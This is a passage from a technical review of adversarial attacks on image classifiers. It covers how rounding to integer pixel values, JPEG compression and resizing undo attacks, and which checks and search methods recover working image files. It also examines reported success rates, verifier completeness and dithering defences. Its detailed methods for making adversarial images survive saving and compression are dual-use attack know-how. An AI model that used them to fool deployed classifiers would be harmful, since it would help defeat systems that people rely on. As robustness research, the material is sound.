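| GINA | 2 | 88.0%, 71.8% | 168, 181 | 44.2%, 33.5% |
| GINA | 4 | 88.2%, 71.9% | 232, 243 | 20.7%, 14.2% |

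The extra options hardly raised the success rate but made the attack harder to detect, so two options per value seem to be enough for an attacker who only wants to fool the classifier. With GINA and four options, an image had a 69.9% chance of fooling both the ordinary classifier and the detector, compared with 5.9% for the original quantiser. The distortion nearly tripled to 232 grey levels, but that still averages only 0.6 of a level per value. These detection rates are probably too favourable to the attacker, because the detector, SRNet, was trained on images made with the fast gradient sign method, not GINA. Bonnet and colleagues left retraining it for later work.

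### Rounding inside the loop

All these methods wait until the attack has finished. An attack can instead round in every iteration, which lets it discover that rounding has undone its progress while it can still respond. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), the attack that Rony proposed as a faster alternative to Carlini and Wagner's, works this way in its quantised version. Each iteration does the following:

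1. Calculate the gradient at the current image and take a step of fixed L2 length along it.
2. Reduce the distortion budget by 5% if the current image fools the network, and raise it by 5% if it doesn't.
3. Rescale the total change so that its L2 length equals the budget.
4. Clip the image to the permitted range and round every value to the nearest integer.

The attack returns the successful image with the least distortion. Every image it tests has whole-number pixel values, so its success rate needs no correction for rounding.

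The 5% figure also follows from the use of integer pixel values. The smallest possible change moves one value by one grey level, and rounding turns any change of between 0.5 and 1.5 levels into a change of one level. Rony therefore wanted the budget to be able to fall from its initial 255 grey levels to below 1.5 within 100 iterations, which takes a reduction of about 5% per iteration.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN with 1,000 iterations always succeeded and averaged an L2 distance of 0.36, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The Carlini and Wagner attack averaged 0.47 and needed more than 21,000 gradient calculations per image. Bonnet and colleagues find it surprising that the comparison let the other attacks use fractional pixel values, since this puts DDN at a disadvantage.

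A distance of 0.36 is about 92 grey levels. In an integer image, each changed value adds at least 1 to the squared distortion, so an image at that distance can differ from its original in at most about 8,500 of its 268,203 values, or 3%. This is close to the 3.7% of values that the quantiser moved even though doing so increased distortion. Both results suggest that the best integer attacks on ordinary networks leave nearly all of an image's values unchanged.

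DDN can recover from a failed rounding in later steps. In the four-pixel example, the shortest real-valued change rounds to (1, 0, 0, 0) and fails, so DDN raises its budget. After three increases of 5%, the change is (0.69, 0.52, 0.35, 0.17), which rounds to (1, 1, 0, 0) and succeeds. This is the shortest integer change that succeeds, and DDN found it by rounding a slightly longer real-valued change, without choosing a rounding direction for any pixel.

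**How rounding erases small steps.** This repair works only if the attack keeps the unrounded change in memory. Rony's printed algorithm does this by adding up the steps separately from the rounded image. But the accompanying text starts each step from the current image, and Bonnet and colleagues describe the attack that way too. If that image consists of whole numbers, rounding erases any pixel change of less than half a level. In the example, a step of length 0.5 from (1, 0, 0, 0) leads to (1.37, 0.27, 0.18, 0.09), which rounds back to (1, 0, 0, 0), so repeating the step would never help. A step of length 0.8 would round to (2, 0, 0, 0), which succeeds but is longer than necessary.

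The limit is severe for large images. A step with an L2 length of s grey levels can change at most 4s² values by half a level or more, whatever the image's size. DDN's steps shrink from 255 grey levels to 2.55, so the last one can alter at most 26 values. The changing budget can still alter the image when the steps are too small, but crudely. After nine failures in a row it has grown by 55%, which turns every change of one level into a change of two.

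A defender can also use rounding to erase small perturbations. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) describes a classifier for binary inputs that rounds each input value to 0 or 1. Its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method stayed the same up to ε = 0.3 and fell sharply at 0.5. For photographs with 256 grey levels, rounding to the nearest level would remove only changes of less than half a level, so it would not affect an attack that changes pixels by whole levels.

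**Adjusting the step to the rounding.** Zhang and colleagues built an attack that first pushes the image across the decision boundary, then moves along the boundary to reduce the distortion. In the second stage, it sets a target for the distortion (the length of the total change) after each step. Rounding would alter this length, so the attack multiplies the step by a factor β and searches for the β at which the rounded image meets the target. This can enlarge a step that rounding would otherwise have shortened or erased. Zhang and colleagues report that 20 iterations of their attack gave less distortion on ImageNet than 100 iterations of DDN, with both attacks producing rounded images.

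Bonnet and colleagues put their quantiser inside DDN in place of rounding to nearest. In each iteration, they choose λ so that the rounded image has the distortion that DDN has scheduled. Calculating the distortion doesn't require the network, so the search for λ adds no network runs. On both the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50, DDN with the quantiser in every iteration did best, followed by unrounded DDN with the quantiser applied at the end, and then DDN with rounding to nearest in every iteration. So rounding in every iteration helps, but choosing the directions well matters more.

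The evidence on DDN conflicts. Rony found that it beat the Carlini and Wagner attack whenever both had 100 iterations. Bonnet and colleagues found it worse than both that attack and projected gradient descent when each attack was limited to 100 gradient calculations. In the steganography tests, DDN succeeded on 83.2% of images with an average L2 distortion of 186 grey levels, while projected gradient descent with the quantiser succeeded on 88.0% with a distortion of 84. The results differ partly because the competing attacks had the quantiser in the later tests, and because DDN's 100 iterations were split into two runs of 50, half the smallest number Rony had used. Each group's results favoured its own method, and nobody has compared the methods using settings chosen with equal care.

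An attack can also prepare for rounding without rounding until the end. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) adds random noise at every step, scaled to the measured rounding error. This favours images that tolerate small disturbances, but the final image still has fractional values, so it can still fail when saving rounds them.

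## Checking after conversion, and what later correction cannot guarantee

Whatever an attack does to prepare for rounding, the attacker can test whether an image still fools the network by converting it to integer pixel values and classifying the result. This denormalisation check takes one extra run of the network. It stops the attacker from counting images broken by rounding as successes, but it can't repair them.

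### The check, step by step

Suppose an attack starts from an integer image d and produces a real-valued candidate v′ that fools the network g. The check then works as follows:

1. Denormalise the candidate to get the integer image d′ = T⁻¹(v′), rounding every value and clipping it to the range from 0 to 255.
2. Measure the distance between d′ and d, and discard d′ if it exceeds the budget.
3. Normalise d′ again, which gives T(d′).
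4. Run the network on T(d′).
5. Keep d′ if the network outputs a wrong class (or the target class, in a targeted attack). Otherwise discard it.

In the four-pixel example, the check would discard the rounded change (1, 0, 0, 0), which falls short of the threshold, and keep (1, 1, 0, 0).

A program that checks d′ but stores v′ must convert v′ again later, perhaps with a function that rounds differently. If the program skips step 3, a network built for inputs from 0 to 1 receives values up to 255, and its output is meaningless. Measuring the distance on v′ instead of d′ can miss a violation of the perturbation budget. The safest check is to save the file, load it with the same code that the classifier uses, and classify the loaded image.

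### DeepConcolic

The tool DeepConcolic generates test images for neural networks. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) adapted it from a software engineering technique called concolic testing, which alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving equations for a new input that would take the program down an untested path. In a neural network, the tests target the artificial neurons, many of which output zero until their input becomes positive. One possible goal, neuron coverage, is to switch on each neuron with at least one test image.

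In each round, DeepConcolic picks a neuron that no test image has switched on, along with the existing image that comes closest to doing so. If the on-off pattern of the earlier layers stays fixed, the network is linear up to that neuron, so linear programming can find the nearest image that switches it on. DeepConcolic adds this image to its collection if it is close enough to one whose class is known. If the network assigns the two images to different classes, the tool has found an adversarial example.

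The linear program treats pixel values as continuous, so its solutions generally contain fractions. Bu and colleagues, who went by the published papers and the source code, report that DeepConcolic denormalises its images before checking them. (The "validity check" that Sun and colleagues describe is a different test, which only measures the distance to a known image.)

The tool's output supports this account. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) prints logs from runs on small pictures of clothing. The five L∞ distances in the logs are almost exactly 4, 8, 12, 15 and 23 grey levels. By default, the tool draws a random minimum distance between 1 and 26.5 grey levels and looks for the nearest image beyond it. Without rounding, the distances would rarely be whole numbers.

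Bu and colleagues ran DeepConcolic on 10,000 MNIST images with neuron coverage as the goal. It produced adversarial examples for 2% of the images both before and after conversion, so the gap was zero. Checking after conversion made the 2% figure accurate but did not increase it. A low rate is expected because DeepConcolic is designed to activate neurons and produces adversarial examples only as a by-product.

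### Checking once or checking every candidate

Checking only the final image takes almost no computation. But an attack that minimises distortion ends near the decision boundary, where rounding is most likely to undo it. Earlier in the run, the attack may have produced several images that would have stayed adversarial after conversion, then replaced them with less distorted ones that don't.

Checking every candidate would catch these. The attack stores the least distorted integer image that has passed so far and returns it at the end. If each candidate independently had a 10% chance of passing, checking 20 would find at least one that passes 88% of the time. But candidates from the same run resemble one another and tend to fail together, so the benefit is smaller.

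For a white-box attack, checking every candidate adds one forward pass through the network per step. Computing the gradient already takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward one, so the check makes the attack roughly a third slower.

A black-box attack needs no separate check if it only submits integer images, because every query tests one. However, many black-box attacks estimate gradients by comparing slightly different copies of an image, and rounding can make those copies identical. If the attack searches with real-valued queries and converts the result afterwards, each failed check wastes the queries that led to it. Bu and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker can quickly replace a failed image, while a black-box attacker may need many more queries.

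Unlike the rounding inside DDN's loop, this kind of check only filters candidates and does not affect the attack's next step.

### Why correction cannot avoid the problem in theory

Bu and colleagues list DeepConcolic and the Carlini and Wagner attack among the few methods that take the discretization problem into account. They nevertheless conclude that checks and lattice search only evade or alleviate the problem and "cannot essentially avoid it in theory". The reason they give is short: both methods round real-valued solutions, so they may produce many useless ones. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

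1. The attack first looks for a real-valued input that fools the network, and only then converts it.
2. Such an input can exist even if no integer image within the budget fools the classifier.
3. If a suitable integer image does exist, rounding can miss it, and so can a local search that starts from the rounded image.
4. A check can reject a failed image but can't produce a better one.

It follows that finding a real adversarial example doesn't guarantee an integer one, even with both kinds of correction.

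Premise 1 is a description of the methods, and premise 4 follows from what a check does. The other two need examples.

**There may be no integer adversarial example within the budget.** There is certainly none when an L∞ budget is below one grey level. A budget of 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.77 grey levels, so the only integer image within it is the original. An attack may fool the network within that budget using non-integer values, but no rounding rule or search can turn the result into an integer adversarial example that stays within it.

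Larger budgets can have the same problem. In the four-pixel example, the shortest change that works has an L2 length of 0.82 grey levels if real values are allowed and 1.41 if only integers are. With a budget between the two, an attacker can find a real-valued solution but no integer one.

A greedy search can stall two changes away from a solution, and there are far too many integer images to try them all. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no solution exists.

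Even a successful repair increases distortion, computing time or the number of queries. The lattice search also needs gradients, which a black-box attacker can only estimate.

The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on what "avoid" means. A check at the end fully prevents researchers from counting images that no longer work, and DeepConcolic has no gap by the measure that Bu and colleagues use. But the check cannot recover real-valued successes that are lost on conversion, and a lattice search recovers only some of them.

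Attacks that move in whole grey levels don't lose successes to rounding. They can still miss an integer adversarial example, just as a lattice search can, so they have no stronger guarantee of finding one. Their advantage is that they never use computation to refine an image that the attacker can't submit.

### What a search without a budget guarantees

One could object that all this matters little if the lattice search nearly always works, as it did in the published tests.

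But these searches had no distortion budget, and without one an integer solution nearly always exists. In a targeted attack, any photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class is a solution. A search could always reach that photograph from the original image by changing one value by one grey level at a time, but the result would be a picture of something else.

A 100% success rate is therefore informative only together with the distortion. On MNIST, the search added hardly any distortion, so it found solutions close to where it started. This is good evidence about those digits and that network, but the method doesn't guarantee that solutions will be close.

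A successful search without a budget therefore always produces an integer adversarial example, but that example may be far from the original. An attacker can add a budget by forbidding every move that would exceed it, but then the search may run out of moves.

### Proofs of robustness carry over, but counterexamples may not

Some programs, called verifiers, try to prove that no adversarial example exists. A typical verifier takes an image and a budget, and tries to prove that the network gives the same class to every real-valued input within that budget. If it succeeds, the proof also covers stored images. Every integer image d′ within the budget becomes a real-valued input T(d′) inside the region, so

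f(d′) = g(T(d′)) = g(T(d)) = f(d).

The classifier f is then robust on that region, and rounding makes no difference. (Computers store T(d′) with a tiny error, so a careful user would make the region very slightly larger than the budget.)

If the verifier finds a real-valued counterexample, however, the network g isn't robust, but the classifier f may still be. In the four-pixel example with an L2 budget of one grey level, the verifier would correctly report that a change of length 0.82 makes the network misclassify, yet the classifier is right on every integer image within the budget.

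This affects a property that the developers of some verifiers value highly. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a true counterexample. Bu and colleagues list four verifiers with this property, BILVNC, MIPVerify, Planet and ReluVal, and argue that they are complete only for the network. For the whole classifier they become incomplete, because they can stop at a counterexample that no image file can produce and so fail to prove that the classifier is robust. The concern is practical as well: in one test, none of MIPVerify's counterexamples still worked after conversion. (The first part of its name stands for mixed-integer programming, but the integers there record which neurons are on. The pixel values are still continuous.)

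A denormalisation check can settle some of these cases. If the converted counterexample is within the budget and still fools the classifier, the classifier isn't robust. Otherwise, the question remains open, because another integer image in the region might fool the classifier.

A verifier could continue from there with a standard method from integer programming. Suppose the failed counterexample has a pixel value of 100.4. The verifier splits the region into one part where that pixel is at most 100 and another where it is at least 101, and examines each part separately. This excludes no integer images, since none has a pixel value between 100 and 101. Repeated splitting must eventually give an answer, because the region contains a finite number of integer images, but it could take too long to be practical. With an L∞ budget of one grey level, the region around an MNIST image can contain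 up to 3^784 integer images, a number with 375 digits. The method is useful only if the verifier can prove large parts of the region safe at once.

Some tools also restrict the search in advance. According to Bu and colleagues, the verifier DLV considers a discrete set of changes, chosen so that its counterexamples remain adversarial after conversion. SafeCV sets pixels only to their minimum or maximum value. Both tools avoid false counterexamples but are incomplete.

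A simpler improvement is to round an L∞ budget down when it isn't a whole number of grey levels, for instance from 76.5 to 76. The verifier then has a smaller region to check, which makes a proof easier, and that region still contains every integer image the original budget allowed.

### The check needs the right converter

A denormalisation check tests an image with one chain of software. If the real classifier processes the file differently, an image that passed the check may still fail to fool it.

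**Unknown normalisation.** A black-box attacker can't safely guess the normalisation from the type of network. Bu and colleagues found two formulas in use for Inception v3 alone: the code for the ZOO attack uses i/255 − 0.5, while the Keras library uses 2i/255 − 1. A real value of 0.2 corresponds to a grey level of 178.5 under the first formula and 153 under the second. An attacker who picks the wrong one will produce an image with the wrong brightness and contrast, which is a bigger problem than rounding errors. Bu and colleagues know of no method for working out a classifier's normalisation from outside.

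The attacker can avoid the issue by submitting image files, as DFA does. The classifier then applies its own normalisation, and its output shows whether the file is adversarial.

The check may round pixel values to the nearest integer while the function that writes the file truncates them. Converting the image to 8-bit integers once, then classifying and saving those same integers, prevents this mismatch.

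**Resizing.** A service that accepts photographs of any size usually has to resize them for the network. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, which can cancel an attack's changes. Suppose the software halves the width and height by averaging blocks of two by two pixels, and the attack has changed each value by one grey level up or down at random. The changes cancel exactly in three blocks out of eight, average half a level in another four, and keep their full size in only one. A change that moves all four pixels in the same direction would keep its full size. An attacker who knows the resizing method can include it in the attack and the check, and otherwise can try to submit an image that already has the right size.

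Many websites compress uploaded photographs as JPEG files, which rounds the image a second time. The encoder separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and describes each block as a sum of patterns, ranging from a flat average to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. The finer patterns generally have larger divisors, so they lose the most precision.

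Decoding the file produces a valid image with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, but it may not be the image that the attacker checked. In the standard brightness table at quality 50 (on a scale up to 100), the divisors run from 10 to 121. If an attack changes all 64 brightness values in a block by one grey level, up or down, the strength of any single pattern changes by at most 8. A pattern that was absent from the original block and has a divisor of 100 would need a strength of 50 to survive rounding, so compression would erase it completely, even though the attack made only whole-number changes.

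### Surviving later processing

An attack can prepare for compression by accounting for it during the search. But rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradients don't show which changes the compression will remove. In their work on protecting photographs from deepfakes, Fardin and colleagues solve this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual when computing the compressed image but treats rounding as if it left each number unchanged when computing the gradient. The search can then favour coarse patterns, which survive better. They measured that at quality 50, 56.5% of the energy in the finest patterns survived compression, compared with at least 95% in the coarsest.

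Fardin and colleagues trained their changes on compression qualities from 95 down to 50. At all nine quality settings they tested, the changes disturbed an image generator more than those from PhotoGuard, an earlier method. This is weak evidence, because they used only four images and measured the generator's error instead of the deepfakes it would produce. They also didn't attack a classifier, though nothing in the technique is specific to generators.

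A defender can use rounding too, by making it much coarser. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) reduced each colour channel from 256 possible values to between 2 and 20 before passing the image to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They tried plain rounding and dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours so that average colours stay about right. The attacks could change each value by up to 3 grey levels. The table shows how many photographs the network still classified correctly.

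| Processing before the network | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Momentum attack | Structure Invariant Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 values, plain rounding | 85.9% | 80.1% | 77.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 values, dithering | 91.7% | 87.8% | 85.2% | 75.2% |
| 20 values, dithering | 94.9% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

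With three possible values, plain rounding sets every pixel value to 0, 127.5 or 255. A change of 3 grey levels survives only if it moves a value across one of the two thresholds between them. If pixel values were spread evenly, this would happen to about 2.3% of them, and rounding would erase the rest of the attack. With 20 values, the spacing is 13.4 levels, and rounding loses most of its protective effect.

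JPEG compression protected about half the photographs from projected gradient descent but almost none from the Structure Invariant Attack, which averages its gradients over many randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image. This attack was not designed specifically to withstand compression.

An integer adversarial example that fails against this defence is still a valid file and may still fool the same network without it. To check whether an image works against the defended system, the attacker has to include the dithering. Belousov and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the dithering and used a straight-through estimator to round images during the search, and report that the defence still worked.

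## How much reported success rates depend on integer images

Researchers use success rates to rank attacks and judge defences, but most measure them on real-valued inputs, without checking whether the attacks still work after denormalisation to integer pixels. Bu and colleagues made the first broad study of how many of these successes would remain once the images were saved to files. They classified 35 methods by reading the papers and some of the code, then ran 20 tools, and concluded that the discretization problem affects 29 of the methods and 14 of the tools.

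### The survey

The 35 methods are 25 attacks and testing tools and 10 verifiers. For each one, Bu and colleagues asked whether it searches among real numbers, whether its authors had considered the conversion to integers, and whether a user could avoid the problem by changing a setting. They counted a method as affected if it searches among real numbers and its authors ignored the conversion. This classification is based on the method's design and doesn't measure how many images fail. For 23 of the 29 affected methods, they found no setting that would easily avoid the problem. Of the other six, the momentum and saliency-map attacks allow whole-number steps, and four rely on other researchers' attacks.

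For the practical test, they ran each tool's official code with its default settings. They attacked the tool's own target network if it came with one, and ran targeted attacks wherever the tool allowed them. Twelve tools attacked a sample of 100 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 100 random classes. Four standard networks classified all of these photographs correctly. The other eight tools attacked MNIST digits, with samples ranging from a single digit to 10,000.

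The table lists 12 of the 20 tools. One of them, the Boundary Attack, needs only the predicted class. It starts from a picture of another class and moves towards the original in small steps, staying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The last column is calculated from the mean squared changes that Bu and colleagues list in an earlier version of the study, assuming that pixel values had a range of width 1.

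| Tool | Network or dataset | Success rate | True success rate | Gap | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | MNIST | 42% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0.3 |
| ZOO | Inception v3 | 58% | 6% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | 94% | 11% | 88% | 12 |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Boundary Attack | VGG19 | 100% | 28% | 72% | 1.1 |
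| DeepXplore | three networks | 65% | 28% | 57% | 37 |
| Planet | MNIST | 100% | 46% | 54% | – |
| NES-PGD | Inception v3 | 100% | 53% | 47% | 7.6 |
| L-BFGS | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% | 23% | 1.2 |
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | 100% | 91% | 9% | 10 |
| Basic iterative method | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |

The total of 14 includes every tool that lost any successes. Eight had gaps above 50%, and six of those had gaps above 70%. Four lost less than a tenth of their successes, and the fast gradient sign method lost three images out of 10,000.

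Of the survey's 20 tools, 14 count as affected on paper and 14 had a gap in practice, but only 12 are in both groups. The momentum and saliency-map attacks should have been vulnerable but had no gap. The fast gradient sign method and the Carlini and Wagner attack had gaps, although their authors had considered integer pixel values. Carlini and Wagner's remedy, the greedy lattice search, was missing from the code that ran on photographs.

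### How far to trust the totals

The journal article contradicts itself about the number of affected methods. In the earlier version, Bu and colleagues listed only the basic iterative method as working with integers from the start. That left 34 methods, or 29 without the five whose authors had considered the problem. In the journal article, they moved a verifier called DSGMK to the integer group, which lowers the count to 28. However, the abstract still gives 29, and DSGMK still appears in the list of real-valued methods with no helpful setting. The difference hardly matters except to someone quoting the figure.

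Some entries for the verifiers are odder. DeepPoly's 2% gap comes from comparing the tool's results at a budget of 0.3 with those at 76/255, the largest whole number of grey levels below 0.3, and not from converting any images. A user could close that gap by choosing 76/255, yet Bu and colleagues count DeepPoly among the tools whose settings can't help. Planet's true success rate of 46% can't be a share of the 20 images listed for it, since each image would be worth five percentage points. The total loss for MIPVerify comes from the tool's quick-start demonstration on one small network.

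The sample sizes limit the precision of the other figures. A true success rate of 53% on 100 photographs has a margin of error of about ten points, so the survey's results can distinguish Bandits from GenAttack but not DeepFool from the Boundary Attack. The survey also tested the tools on different networks with different budgets, and only some had a target class. Bu and colleagues warn that these differences may make comparisons between the tools unfair.

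The drop in success rate after conversion to integers varies even for a single tool. GenAttack kept 91 of its 100 successes at its default budget of 0.05. At a budget of 10 grey levels, it succeeded on 97% of the photographs before conversion and 56% after. In the comparison with DFA, which used the same network and budget, it kept 84% of its successes in targeted attacks and needed less than half as many queries, perhaps because the target class was easier to reach.

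Bu and colleagues found that changing the settings could remove the gap for one of the 14 affected tools and reduce it for three more, the Carlini and Wagner attack, NES-PGD and the Boundary Attack. They didn't change the code, because doing so could make other people's tools look worse than they are. "Cannot avoid" in their results therefore means that the published settings don't help, and rounding inside the loop may work much better.

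### When conversion changes the ranking

The comparison with DFA is a fairer test of the black-box attacks, because they were all run against Inception v3 with the same 100 photographs. The table shows the untargeted results. Its last column divides the average number of queries by the true success rate, which gives approximately how many queries an attacker needs to produce one working image file, if they move on to another photograph after each failure.

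| Attack | Success rate | True success rate | Average queries | Queries per working file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 57% | 2,224 | 3,900 |
| GenAttack | 100% | 93% | 4,008 | 4,300 |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 77% | 4,741 | 6,200 |
| Bandits | 100% | 12% | 4,595 | 38,000 |

Before conversion, Bandits has the same success rate as NES-PGD and uses slightly fewer queries. After conversion, it needs about six times as many queries as NES-PGD per working file. AutoZOOM, a faster successor to ZOO, still needs the fewest, even though it loses 43% of its successes. But its task was easier, because Bu and colleagues gave it an L2 budget of 20, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The other attacks could reach about that much L2 distortion only by changing every value by the full 10 grey levels they were allowed. With an L2 budget of 12, AutoZOOM's average rose to 4,971 queries.

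A much simpler attack also outperforms Bandits once the images are converted to integers. The attacker makes an image with the fast gradient sign method on a different network, ResNet-50, and submits it to Inception v3. This succeeded on only 38% of the photographs, a far lower rate than Bandits achieved on real-valued inputs. But every successful image still worked after conversion, so the attack produced three times as many working files as Bandits. A researcher who chose between the two from their published success rates would probably pick Bandits, the less effective attack on integer images.

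### Which conversion the survey used

Bu and colleagues write that values are rounded down by default, but the largest conversion errors in the earlier version of their study, about 0.5 grey levels, point to rounding to nearest. Tests by Zhu and colleagues point the same way. On Inception v3, about 25% of their Carlini and Wagner examples remained adversarial after rounding to nearest, compared with 82% after truncation. The survey's figure of 10% is much closer to the 25%. The two studies used different images and possibly different settings, but so large a loss would be hard to explain if the denormaliser truncated values.

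If the tools did round to nearest, truncation can't explain the gaps above one half. Rounding can still erase small changes, which can explain the gap for the Carlini and Wagner attack, whose average change is 0.3 grey levels. This can't explain the gap for Bandits, because its average change of 12 levels is 24 times the largest rounding error. A thin margin would explain the loss of about half of Bandits' successes, but not 88%. It explains the NES-PGD results much better, with changes of nearly 8 levels and a loss of 47%.

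The Boundary Attack is a good test of that account because it is designed to follow the boundary. Bu and colleagues ran it with three settings, and its success rate before conversion was 100% with all three.

| Setting | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 iterations, adaptive step | 1.1 | 28% |
| 1,000 iterations, adaptive step | 4.8 | 51% |
| 1,000 iterations, fixed step of 1/255 | 32 | 62% |

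Rounding barely alters a perturbation when the changes are 32 grey levels, but more than a third of the images still failed. The true success rates in the last two rows are close to what symmetric noise would produce in images almost on the boundary. More iterations reduced the distortion but also lowered the true success rate to well below half.

Neither explanation fits DeepFool. Its true success rate hardly rose when Bu and colleagues raised its overshoot setting from 1.02 to 2. If the setting multiplies the whole change, as its default suggests, a value of 2 should move the image about as far past the estimated boundary as the original was short of it, so rounding should undo very few of the attacks. L-BFGS started from the same average change of 1.2 levels and kept 77% of its successes, though on another network.

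Something else in the processing may have damaged these images, since some conversion code has worse faults than rounding. In the forum thread *A small bug for torchvision.transforms*, a PyTorch user reports that the library's conversion to an image multiplied values by 255 and changed them to 8-bit integers without clipping. Out-of-range values then wrapped around, so −1.34 became 255 instead of 0, turning a black value white. The `save_image` code quoted in the thread *Float vs. Int in torchvision.utils.save_image* avoids this by clipping first.

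Wrapping probably isn't the cause for DeepFool, because it would have produced conversion errors of around 255 grey levels, and the reported maximum is about 0.5. The stray black and white dots would also be more likely to help an untargeted attack than to undo it. A more plausible cause is that the software resized the saved image again when loading it, which would blur the attack's fine pattern even if every value had been rounded correctly. Testing this would require rerunning DeepFool and Bandits, saving the images, and comparing the values that reach the network before and after saving.

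Users have also reported adversarial examples that stopped working once saved. Bu and colleagues cite their questions on the public code pages of DeepXplore, Foolbox and CleverHans, another attack library, and attribute the failures to the discretization problem. That is likely in many cases, but resizing the image again or saving it in a lossy format could cause the same failure.

### An attack that lost almost nothing

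*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports a far smaller effect. Its attack on black-box networks, EigenBA, uses a second network, whose parameters the attacker knows, to find the directions in which a small change to the image most alters that network's internal representation. It then submits the image to the black-box network with a small step along one of these directions, tries the opposite step if the first doesn't help, and keeps whichever lowers the probability of the correct class.

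Zhou and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target and ResNet-18 as the helper. They ran it once with real-valued images and once with every value rounded to the nearest grey level after each update.

| | Success rate | Average queries, successful attacks | Average queries, all attacks | Average L2 distortion (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
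| No rounding | 98.6% | 383 | 518 | 3.622 |
| Rounding after each update | 98.8% | 503 | 617 | 3.797 |

Distortion rose by 5%, and successful attacks needed 31% more queries. The paper calls these increases slight, which is fair for the distortion, but the extra queries matter to an attacker who pays for each one.

The size of the changes explains part of the contrast with the survey. EigenBA's total change averages about 2.4 grey levels per value, eight times that of the Carlini and Wagner attack on Inception v3, so rounding erases less of it. Rounding affects the individual steps more. Each has an L2 length of 0.4, which would change each value by only 0.26 of a grey level if spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values. Rounding would return most values to where they were, but on the rough model used earlier for small random changes, about half of the step's effect would remain.

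The more important difference is when the rounding happens. Bu and colleagues rounded each image once, after the attack had stopped, so the attack could not correct for it. EigenBA continues from the rounded image and can make up for lost progress with further steps, which would explain the extra queries. The two results are therefore compatible, since Bu and colleagues measured the loss from rounding only at the end, while the EigenBA result reflects the extra queries needed when rounding happens during the attack.

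Zhou and colleagues round the image after each EigenBA update, but they don't state whether they test the rounded image again before declaring success. If they don't retest it, rounding could undo the last step of some attacks they count as successful.

### Must an attacker submit an image file?

These losses matter only if the attacker has to supply integers. The NIPS 2017 competition allowed any floating-point input, on the grounds that someone might upload a specially built PNG file. Bonnet and colleagues replied that such a file attacks the image loader, and that an outside attacker can't feed numbers to the network directly.

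Even without trick files, there is a case for real-valued inputs, because many classifiers crop or resize a picture before passing it to the network, and resizing can produce fractional pixel values. A researcher who allows only 256 values at the network's input may then exclude inputs that an ordinary photograph could produce. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs need not be whole numbers, but reply that the resizing happens inside the classifier, where the attacker has no access, so the attacker must change the picture before it is cropped or resized.

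This reply settles what the attacker can control, but it also shows that requiring whole numbers at the network's input can be too strict. Suppose a service shrinks an uploaded picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 299 by 299 by simple averaging and doesn't round the result. Each value the network reads is then an average of about 11 stored values. Changing one stored value by one grey level moves that average by about an eleventh of a level, so the attacker can get much closer to a real-valued solution than with a picture that is already the right size. This advantage disappears if the service rounds after resizing, as it may well do.

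An attack on a deployed service should be judged by whether the image file still works after all the service's own processing. Research on the network itself can reasonably use real-valued inputs. Problems arise when researchers measure one and draw conclusions about the other. Bonnet and colleagues give the example of papers on defences, which typically measure accuracy on ordinary stored images but robustness on attacked images that could not be stored in a file.

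They also found that 88% of 25 papers on adversarial attacks at two large computer-vision conferences in 2019 proposed attacks whose results are not digital images. Of the other three, two attacked systems in the physical world, through printed patches or patterns on a screen, and only the DDN paper produced integer images for a digital attack. (They name the conferences as CVPR and ECCV, but there was no ECCV in 2019, and the papers in their reference list come from ICCV.) Many of the 25 papers print their adversarial examples, which had to be converted to integers for publication and so may no longer fool the network.

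Bu and colleagues expect rounding to have no effect on physical attacks, in which someone prints or displays the image, presumably because the printer and camera alter it far more. They still consider integer images worth testing, partly because an attacker who can't fool a classifier with a file will also struggle to fool it with a printed picture.

### Practice since 2019

The 88% figure is seven years old and shouldn't be used to describe current practice. Some recent work still makes the same assumption. AttackBench (2024) and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) both allow pixels to take any real value from 0 to 1. These benchmarks may still score integer images, since an attack with whole-number steps would produce them anyway. Fardin and colleagues, who use steps of half a grey level, and *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also work with fractional values.

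The test in which Foolbox's default search raised the gap from 0% to 90% used a version from about 2019, so it doesn't show how the library behaves today.

Bu and colleagues recommend that researchers measure success on integer adversarial examples. A paper that follows this advice also needs to name the function that converted the images to integers, because two functions in the same library can produce different files from the same attack's output.
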